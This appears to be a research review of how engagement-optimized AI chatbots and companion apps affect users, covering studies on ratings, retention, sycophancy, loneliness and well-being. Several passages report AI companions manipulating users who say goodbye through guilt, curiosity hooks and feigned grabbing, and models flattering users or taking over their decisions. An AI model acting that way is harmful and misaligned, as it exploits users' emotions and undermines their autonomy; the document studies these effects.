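| Better content, no hooks | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the model, a session of ten items can have a value of 10 or 0 to the user, and session length alone doesn't show which. If a company kept adding hooks, sessions would grow from five items to ten, and then users would suddenly quit altogether. The company in the model is trying to make people happy, and it goes wrong only because it assumes that people do what they want to do.

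Hooks aren't always bad. If more gripping content is also better, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge.

Return visits are stronger evidence of benefit in the model than in the theory of wanting. In the model, System 2 decides whether to visit and correctly foresees how the session will go, so a visit is a sign that the user expects to benefit. Real people are worse at forecasting, as the research on forgotten adaptation shows. The model also leaves out any effect of past use on later enjoyment. It therefore explains why a single session ran too long better than it explains why a subscription disappointed after six months.

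*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to cover users who try to train the algorithm by ignoring content they don't really want. Turning down tempting content shows the algorithm what they prefer, but it means giving up some fun now for better suggestions later. Only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and the algorithm draws the rest towards whatever keeps them engaged. A low-effort way to object, such as one extra click, makes steering the algorithm much easier. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating people's feelings, even when this delays their progress. To change its behavior, users would have to turn down comforting replies, which few people will do when they are upset.

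### Staying after goodbye

A user who says goodbye has made it fairly clear that they want to leave, so goodbyes are a good place to look for engagement that people didn't choose. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye made an emotional appeal to stay. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few pretended to grab the user by the arm.

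The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, made no such appeals. The test can't establish whether the companies intended these appeals. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive character may behave that way because its creator wrote it to. Two years earlier, Chai had published its method for lengthening conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, so training for engagement doesn't always produce such appeals.

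To test whether the appeals work, the researchers paid 1,161 adults to chat with a companion they had built. After 15 minutes, each person sent a goodbye message and received either a polite farewell or one of five appeals, chosen at random. People who got the polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four appeals also worked, though less well.

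The extra time didn't come from enjoyment. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after all five appeals. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the chatbot.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" message with a neutral goodbye after a 15-minute chat. The message raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was 57 with the message and 58 without it. For enjoyment, people rated whether it would be fun to continue, so the extra minute may have been better or worse than they expected.

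A company that judged its app by session length would count all of these appeals as improvements. It might hope that the bad ones would show up later as lost customers. To test this, the researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional app and asked whether they would consider giving the app up. Their willingness to do so scored 74 out of 100 after the arm-grabbing message, 46 after a neutral reply, and 43 after the "one more thing" message, which had kept people talking longest. People who met the same trick every night might tire of it, and a 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute adds that curiosity hooks people less easily when they sense an intent to manipulate them. The researchers found that people stayed engaged for a minute or two without enjoying it, but they didn't track anyone's well-being, so any effect over a year is a guess.

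### What ratings and retention get right

Companies should still listen to their users. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that people who reacted well to the chatbot on their first day were more likely to be using it in their second week. When the share of hearts in a person's feedback was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These differences are modest, since odds that are 8% higher would raise a 50% chance of staying to about 52%.

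Retention is also evidence of value, because people have other uses for their time and money, and many give up on products that disappoint them. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they trap most people. A user who comes back after a month away, without a notification, is better evidence of the app's value than one who stays another ten minutes tonight. But signals like this are hard to train on. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than heart reactions are, which helps explain why companies rely on quick reactions.

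Outside raters may not judge these effects better than users do. Han and colleagues argue that the experts who usually rate replies follow a company's guidelines and may not share the priorities of ordinary users. A widower may understand what his evening chats do for him better than an annotator who has read ten of his messages. Healthy people misjudge life with a chronic illness, and people who have never used a companion app could be just as wrong about its users.

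Early ratings can also be too low. Suppose a version C of the chatbot starts at 1 point of pleasure and gains a quarter of a point each week as it learns about its user. It would score below version B in a one-week test, match B's pleasure after four weeks and pass B's running total after eight. Ratings of the cool, formal AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial followed a somewhat similar pattern, rising from session to session. Nobody knows how common products like version C could be.

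Ratings can reflect regret if it comes soon enough. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. An AI classifier flagged those in which Claude might be distorting someone's beliefs, making moral judgments on their behalf or scripting their personal decisions. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

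The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had occurred. People who sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to the same conversation to say they regretted it ("it wasn't me"), gave ratings well below average. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false, so their ratings did not reflect the harm.

This is probably the most direct evidence that thumbs-ups can favor the wrong conversations, but it doesn't show how the same people would have rated a different reply. People who ask for personal guidance may also be more generous raters, although the pattern held across every subject area the researchers checked. In most of these conversations, the harm was only a possibility.

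### The "alignment myopia" argument

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) takes these worries furthest. It argues that developers train AI to satisfy people in the moment and neglect the effects of repeated use. It sets out short-term benefits and long-term risks in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. For example, a companion might relieve a user's loneliness this week but over time leave them less patient with other people, who disagree and have needs of their own.

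Moving away from ratings probably won't solve the problem by itself. Some developers now also train models on written principles, but these methods still mostly judge one reply at a time. Similarly, designers of recommender systems, the software that picks videos and posts, realized that clicks were a poor guide to people's interests and began to aim for "long-term value". But they measured it mainly by whether people kept using the platform.

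Some steps in this argument have more direct evidence than others. OpenAI, Meta and Chai have all described training on short-term feedback. There is fair evidence, including the GPT-4o case and the Claude ratings, that this feedback sometimes favors bad behavior. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes gave higher scores to replies that took decisions away from users. They had written the test prompts to provoke such replies, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

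There is less evidence that people end up worse off as a result. Denton and colleagues present no new data, and many of the studies they cite are about AI use in general. One followed cancer specialists for a year and found that their expertise gradually eroded, but that could happen with a model that wasn't trained on ratings. Work by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues is more relevant, because it links sycophantic AI to finding human company more effortful and less satisfying over time, and ratings are known to encourage sycophancy. To test whether training on ratings leaves people worse off, researchers would have to train two models on different kinds of feedback, randomly assign people to them and follow those people for months. Denton and colleagues cite no study that does this, and they accept that long-run outcomes are hard to trace to a particular model behavior when so much else affects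 people's lives.

The argument is a plausible hypothesis, and its first half has good support. It gives companies a strong reason to measure later effects on their users, but much less reason to override what users say they want now. Denton and colleagues raise the danger of paternalism, and they ask developers to state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and by whose values. A company that ended every conversation after an hour for the user's own good would have to answer those questions, and it would currently have little evidence that an hour was the right limit.

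## What do randomized trials find over weeks of AI use?

The best evidence on the effects of repeated use comes from trials in which researchers pay people to talk to an AI for days or weeks. Kirk and colleagues ran the trial that tests adaptation most directly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, whose replies differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 were still taking part at the end.

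To make the five versions, the researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies relationship-seeking replies, such as those that joke, claim feelings or show an interest in the user's life. Adding some of this pattern while the model writes makes its replies warmer, and subtracting some makes them cooler. This method gives finer control than a written instruction, and users are less likely to talk the model out of the intended behavior.

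Two versions were warmer than ordinary Llama, two were cooler and one was unchanged. The researchers also randomized the topic and the AI's memory. Half the participants discussed their own emotional lives while the rest debated British policy, and half had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and came back a month later.

### How quickly the warmth wore off

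The warm versions' early lead of 11 points for being engaging shrank to 4 by the twentieth session, as ratings of the warm versions slipped and ratings of the cool ones rose. Together the two trends took 0.36 points off the lead each session. If both are straight lines, the lead at session n is:

lead = 11 − 0.36 × (n − 1)

This reaches zero at about session 32, twelve sessions after the trial ended.

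That is a poor forecast, though, because adaptation often slows over time, and the lead could have settled at two or three points. The researchers also paid people to come back, which probably kept some bored users from leaving.

A shift in how people used the rating scale could also explain some of the change. Each person used only one version and may have come to treat it as normal after twenty sessions, which would pull both sets of ratings toward the middle even if nobody's enjoyment had changed. Harsher judging alone would not explain the results, because ratings of the cool versions rose.

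Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were almost the same for the warm and cool versions (a gap of 0.2 points) and stayed that way over the month, so people must have tired of the warm AI's manner. Emotional topics followed a similar pattern to warmth. People liked the AI 3.9 points more after a first conversation about their feelings than after one about policy, but this advantage shrank by 0.2 points a session.

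People most liked the version halfway between ordinary Llama and the warmest setting. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from ordinary Llama to the version people liked most. Companies seem to have ended up fairly close to the level of warmth that people enjoy most, which is also the level at which attachment was strongest.

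### Wanting it more and liking it less

At the end of each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. This rating, which the researchers call separation distress, averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cool ones. Over the month it rose by about 2 points a week across the trial, and somewhat faster with the warm versions, while people felt less and less understood by the AI. Those with a warm version also ended up about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

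Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking is a reason to look for this pattern, but sadness is a rough measure of wanting. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose their AI, and people can be sad on the last day of a holiday without craving another. The researchers also collected one measure of behavior, whether participants would spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, and 44% did.

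The researchers then grouped people by how their own ratings of wanting and liking the AI had changed. Both rose for 45% of people, and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming.

The 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell includes people with all five versions, even the coolest, so it isn't the share of people whom warm AI made dependent. It is also below the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. In most people, wanting and liking moved together, as they usually do.

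The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cool one, about one extra person ended up wanting the AI more and liking it less. When a warm AI was combined with emotional topics, which is closest to how people use companion apps, it was one in every 11. The second estimate is firmer than the first, which is shaky because the researchers tested only for an increase. A test for a difference in either direction would have put the first estimate right at the usual threshold for significance.

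### No visible effect on health

Before and after the four weeks, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined these into one score for emotional health and one for social health. At the end of the month, the estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cool groups was 0.00 SD, with a range of uncertainty from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04 SD, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10.

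These ranges are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small effect on emotional health. A change of 0.05 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. But everyone in the comparison was using an AI, so comparing a warm chatbot with a cool one couldn't show whether four weeks with any chatbot had made all of them slightly better or worse off.

The topic of conversation did have a small effect. People who talked with a chatbot about their feelings for a month finished with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who debated policy with one. The researchers also compared both groups with people who had only one session. The policy group had better emotional health than the single-session group, and the feelings group had about the same, so the gap may reflect a benefit from debating policy rather than harm from discussing feelings.

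However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people in that comparison to one session or four weeks of sessions. The two studies drew on the same pool of volunteers, and the researchers adjusted for people's health at the start, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The finding that people were more likely to say goodbye after a month than after a single session has the same problem. The paper also gives the policy group's gain as 0.09 SD with a range from 0.08 to 0.25, which looks like a misprint.

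People's mood right after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with a warm AI than with a cool version, but this advantage also faded over the month.

### An AI that agrees with everything

Warmer models tend to flatter users more. When Kirk and colleagues changed their model from very cool to very warm, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89%, though these settings were more extreme than any in the trial. So a trial that varies warmth partly measures the effects of the model agreeing with users more.

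Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested the effect of an AI's agreement by itself. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, choosing from a list of personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, in which the user might be about to do something unwise and easy agreement could be harmful.

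People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. That difference of 0.20 SD would move an average person down to about the 42nd percentile. People with the sycophantic AI didn't spend less time with others, but they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's.

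The researchers think the AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends, who then fail to meet it. Rising aspirations can spoil a new house or phone in a similar way. People with the neutral AI felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. That analysis is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomized which AI people used, not how understood they felt. They also tested another explanation, that a flattering AI turns people against whoever they complain about. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more.

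The finding deserves attention but has two weaknesses. First, social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, and the sycophantic and neutral groups didn't differ significantly on three of the main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average. Second, the question about social satisfaction was in the surveys between the first and last, which the group without AI didn't fill in. So the sycophantic AI may have made people's social lives feel worse, or the neutral AI may have made them feel better.

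People with the sycophantic AI also felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial this feeling declined. The two trials used different models and questions, and participants in the American trial brought a fresh personal problem each time, which may have kept the AI's sympathy from losing its effect. In both trials, the other good feelings stayed flat or faded.

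In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, for three messages each, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

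A company running this as a product test would release the sycophantic version. The three-week trial gives it a modest reason not to. The two results come from different participants, so nobody knows whether the people who prefer sycophancy are the ones whose social lives suffer from it.

### Memory and voice

An AI that remembers its user has not so far had larger effects, which is surprising if feeling understood matters this much. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial noticed whether their AI had a memory, rating it 84 out of 100 for remembering them with the feature and 33 without, but memory changed neither their enjoyment nor their health.

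*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, looked at personalization in more detail. In it, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the AI remembered earlier sessions. For another, it had a profile of the user drawn from a long survey, and for the third it had neither. People felt closer to the AI each day, at about the same rate in all three groups. Personalization didn't significantly change how much people said they had disclosed, how much they regretted sharing, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the AI.

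The one exception was that people whose AI had their survey profile finished the week more comfortable asking human experts for advice, by 0.29 SD, than people whose AI knew nothing about them. The researchers suggest that an AI with a profile of its user seems more like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for people. The finding needs to be replicated, because it is one result among many tests and five days is a very short time to observe adaptation.

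MIT and OpenAI together ran the largest trial of voice chat, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more expressive one. The researchers also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

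On average, people were slightly less lonely by the end of the month and socialized slightly less. The researchers point out that the season could have caused both changes, since the trial had no group without a chatbot.

The voice groups ended up slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who chose their topics freely, but less dependent. These differences are tiny, and the researchers calculated them by adjusting for the time each person spent with the chatbot, which is a problem because the version itself affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one.

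Six minutes a day was therefore typical for voice users, but a text user who spent that long was unusually keen. If keen users tend to be lonelier, the adjustment compares lonelier text users with typical voice users, which makes voice look better than it is.

### Relief that wears off overnight

Other trials compare an AI with a non-AI alternative, and most measure loneliness. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points with either the AI or the stranger. It fell by 3 points with YouTube, which could have been chance, and rose by 5 points among people who did nothing.

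In another experiment, with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion and by only 2.1 after a chat with a formal assistant built on the same model. Most of the difference seemed to come from how heard people felt.

The researchers ran a seven-day version to see whether the relief lasted. In it, 314 people chatted with the companion for 15 minutes every day, and 362 only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell by about 6 points (0.20 SD) after each chat. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant for the rest of the week.

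Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, which only answered questions. The chatbot group scored about 5 points lower overall, but this comparison used the answers they gave immediately after a chat. Just before their chats, they averaged 36.6. The control group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. By the next day, people who had chatted seem to have been about as lonely as people who hadn't. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) likewise describes the benefit as immediate rather than lasting relief.

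Daily comfort that wears off overnight still has some value, but it would disappoint someone who hoped for a lasting reduction in loneliness.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested that hope by assigning 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Those who texted Sam reported less negative mood after their chats but ended up no less lonely than those who kept a journal.

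This happened even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. The students gave less back to Sam, and Li suspects that caring for someone else is part of what makes people feel less alone. Talking to a fellow student may also have helped because it could lead to further contact. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students with a human partner swapped contact details when the study ended.

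The comparison wasn't quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting. De Freitas also notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for a chatbot to help, and they were surrounded by potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

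In another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect participants thought the activity had on their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

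After one and two weeks, Replika users did report a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to, by about half a point on a 5-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant by the third week. A company could interpret this as a greater desire for human contact, and a critic could interpret it as a need that Replika left unmet. Participants weren't asked whose company they wanted, so the results can't distinguish between these interpretations.

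Replika users who saw more human qualities in the chatbot also said it had helped their relationships more. But their scores on a standard questionnaire about social health were no better than anyone else's. Either the questionnaire missed a real benefit, or people who are fond of a chatbot credit it with benefits it didn't produce. De Freitas reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which is evidence against the view that companion chatbots are addictive for most people.

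### A wellness app with better results

The clearest positive result over several weeks comes from a trial of Flourish, the wellness app that made no emotional appeals when users said goodbye. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either the app or a waiting list. Students with the app were supposed to use it at least twice a week for six weeks.

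At the end, the app users reported more positive emotion than the waiting group, by 0.33 SD, up from 0.23 SD at four weeks. This benefit was growing while most of the good feelings in Kirk and colleagues' trial were fading. The app users' loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging rose. Their scores for flourishing, which includes meaning and relationships, held steady while the waiting group's fell slightly. The app had no significant effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress.

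Unlike a typical companion, Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, holds short conversations and then prompts people to do something, such as write in a journal or compliment someone. Students used it for about 5 to 20 minutes a week. The researchers suspect that the real-world activities helped, but the trial didn't test them separately. If the benefit came from complimenting people, it may have little to do with having an AI to talk to, and it wouldn't be surprising if the benefit grew as friendships developed.

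There are reasons for caution about these results. Two of the researchers work for the company and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. Most of the positive results would each arise by chance two to five times in a hundred if the app had no effect, and the researchers tested many outcomes. The students also knew whether they had the app, so those who had it may have reported feeling better because they expected to, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge.

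Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, gave a mental-health chatbot to 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. Within ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 SD and anxiety by 0.79 SD, far more than in any of the randomized trials. The chatbot may have helped a great deal, but many people who seek help at a low point would have improved anyway, and without a comparison group the study can't show how much of the change was due to the chatbot.

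### What heavier use does and doesn't tell us

In Fang and colleagues' month-long randomized trial, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The trial doesn't show that heavier use caused these outcomes, because the researchers randomized the chatbot's version and the conversation topic but let people choose how long to chat. Average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28.

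The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but can't account for events during the month. For example, a breakup in week two could make someone both lonelier and more talkative.

In other studies, heavier use correlates with better results. People who sent more messages in De Freitas and colleagues' seven-day experiment got slightly more relief from each chat, and the more engaged users in the mental-health pilot improved more. These correlations have the same weakness, since people may well use a chatbot more because it is helping them. To measure the effect of extra time, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

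### Compared with what?

The table sets out what each randomized trial compared, leaving out results that rest only on how much people used the AI.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for 4 weeks | Warm AI with cool AI | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for 3 weeks | Sycophantic AI with neutral AI | Social satisfaction 0.20 SD lower |
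| Fang and colleagues | 981 for 4 weeks | Voice with text | Slightly less loneliness, after a doubtful adjustment |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 for 5 days | Personalized AI with ordinary AI | No difference in closeness to the AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for 3 weeks | Replika with word games | No difference in loneliness |
| Li and colleagues | 296 for 2 weeks | Chatbot with a journal and with a human peer | No better than the journal; only the peer reduced loneliness |
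| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 for 1 week | Chatbot with a daily survey | Less loneliness just after each chat |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 for 6 weeks | Wellness app with a waiting list | Positive emotion 0.33 SD higher |

The AI did best in the last two rows, where the other group got little or nothing. It did no better than puzzles or a journal. A single chatbot could produce all these results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose any pleasant daily task in a study reduces loneliness by 3 points, talking to a chatbot adds 1 point to that reduction, and texting a person adds 5. The chatbot would then beat a waiting list by 4 points and a journal by 1, which a small trial would probably miss, and it would lose to the human partner by 4. It would show no effect compared with another chatbot.

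The comparison group doesn't fully explain the differences between these results. De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness minutes after a chat, while Li and colleagues asked at the end of two weeks, so relief that fades overnight would show up only in the De Freitas study. Flourish and Replika are also different products. Nobody has tested them against the same alternative, so we can't tell how much of Flourish's success comes from its design and how much from being compared with a waiting list.

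The right comparison depends on its purpose. A company deciding how warm to make its chatbot needs to compare one version with another. Li's trial is most relevant to a student who could be texting a classmate. For a housebound widower who would otherwise spend the evening alone, a comparison with nothing is more realistic, and those results are fairly encouraging, at least in the short run.

But almost nobody in these trials was like him. The researchers mostly recruited students and members of paid online panels, told them how often to use the AI, and usually suggested what to talk about. People who download a companion app because they are lonely, and who can talk to it for three hours a night, could fare much better or much worse than these participants.

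## What happens over a year of use, and when people stop?

Most of what researchers know about people who chose to use a companion app comes from surveys. A single survey can't show whether the app made people lonely or they started using it because they were lonely, but repeated surveys of the same people can at least show which change came first.

### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Between 26% and 30% of them used chatbots socially at any one time, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as looking for company.

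The researchers surveyed people every four months and checked whether a change in one answer predicted a later change in another. For example, two women might feel equally isolated in January, but one has begun talking to chatbots more. If people who increased their use tend to be more isolated by May than those who didn't, the extra use came before the extra isolation.

When emotional isolation was measured with a single question, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

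It is hard to know which measure to trust on this point. The single question is noisy, since a bad week can change the answer. The broader measure is more stable, so a few months of chatbot use might not shift it much even if the use does some harm. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer because it appeared on both measures. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

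Knowing which change came first doesn't establish the cause, either. Suppose someone's best friend moves away in March. They might chat to an AI more in April and feel lonelier still by August as the friend's absence sinks in, even if the AI had no effect. The researchers asked about major events such as breakups and relocations, and these didn't lead to more chatbot use, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. But they couldn't ask about everything, and fewer than half the participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys.

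### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Americans who had already chosen to use Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the start, everyone had used the platform for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year. The study therefore provides little evidence about the first few weeks of use, when novelty would be wearing off.

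About a quarter of those who answered again (108 people) had stopped using the chatbots. The heaviest users were the most likely to continue. A year later, they also tended to use the chatbots more for companionship and to confide in them more, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had done so at the start. Among the 331 people who continued, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The relationship seems to deepen for people who stay, though those who got bored may have left.

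The researchers then looked at well-being, which they measured with questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support. Heavy use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, once they allowed for people's initial well-being and their later use. They did find small indirect links. An indirect link is the product of two steps:

indirect link = (early use → later use) × (later use → later well-being)

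For intensity of use, this came to −0.03 SD. Adding the direct estimate, also −0.03, gives a total of about −0.06 SD. Someone who used the chatbots one SD more than average at the start would be at about the 48th percentile of well-being a year later instead of the 50th.

Zhang and colleagues think the explanation is displacement, meaning that chatbot use crowds out time with people. At the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation (SD) more intensely spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each additional SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a very small effect on well-being, −0.02 SD.

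The order of these steps is an assumption. The researchers measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, and they hadn't asked about time with people in the first one. The same pattern would appear if someone drifted away from his friends for some other reason, became unhappy and then started chatting more, or if depression came first and led him to see people less and chat more.

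Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who did answer had lower well-being at the start and used the chatbots less intensely. The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured. For example, people whose lives had improved might well have stopped both using Character.AI and taking paid surveys.

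### Snapshots, posts and logs

Many of the same researchers had earlier run a one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or partner. In the complete chat histories that 244 people donated, more than 80% of sessions centered on emotional and social support. Asking people why they use a chatbot could therefore miss most use for companionship.

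Heavier chatbot use was associated with higher well-being overall, but with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially those who had come for companionship. A single survey can't show whether the chatbots caused either pattern.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people before and after they took up a companion. They identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had written in similar ways but posted about Alexa or Google Assistant, or about neither.

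Afterwards, software detected more signs of loneliness in the Replika users' posts, relative to both comparison groups. The differences were 106% and 63%, which correspond to only 0.19 and 0.14 SD. Most of the gap seems to have opened because lonely language became rarer in the comparison groups, while it barely changed among Replika users. Signs of suicidal thinking also increased relative to both groups, by 0.12 and 0.19 SD.

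People often turn to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Finnish research institute HIIT's account of the study. Matching people on a year of posts can't account for a breakup the previous week. Joining a forum about companionship may also lead people to write more about loneliness without feeling lonelier. Some of the distress may have come from Replika's removal of a popular feature in February 2023, which upset many users.

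OpenAI's own analysis of ChatGPT use also found that social conversations are rare. It draws on usage records rather than people's memories or public posts, but these records can't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI, a method economists had already used on social media. In May and June 2026, they recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The treatment group earned $80 for giving up AI for 14 days, while the control group earned $5.71 for giving it up for one day.

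The drop in loneliness of 0.10 SD is surprising because few of these people used AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet people in the 14-day group saw others in person more often than the control group did (by 0.18 SD) and felt better supported (by 0.10 SD). The gap between the groups in how many people they talked to each day grew over the two weeks, and the 14-day group spent no less time working.

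Some of them described how this happened. About 8% of those who wrote about their social lives said they had asked people for help they would normally have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. Even a minor question like this is a reason to phone someone. In 19% of answers, people described seeking more contact in general. While 42% said their social lives had improved, 42% reported little or no change, and 9% said their social lives were worse or mixed.

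Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. This may be because long-standing users had made AI a bigger part of their routines. People who signed up early may also differ from those who signed up later.

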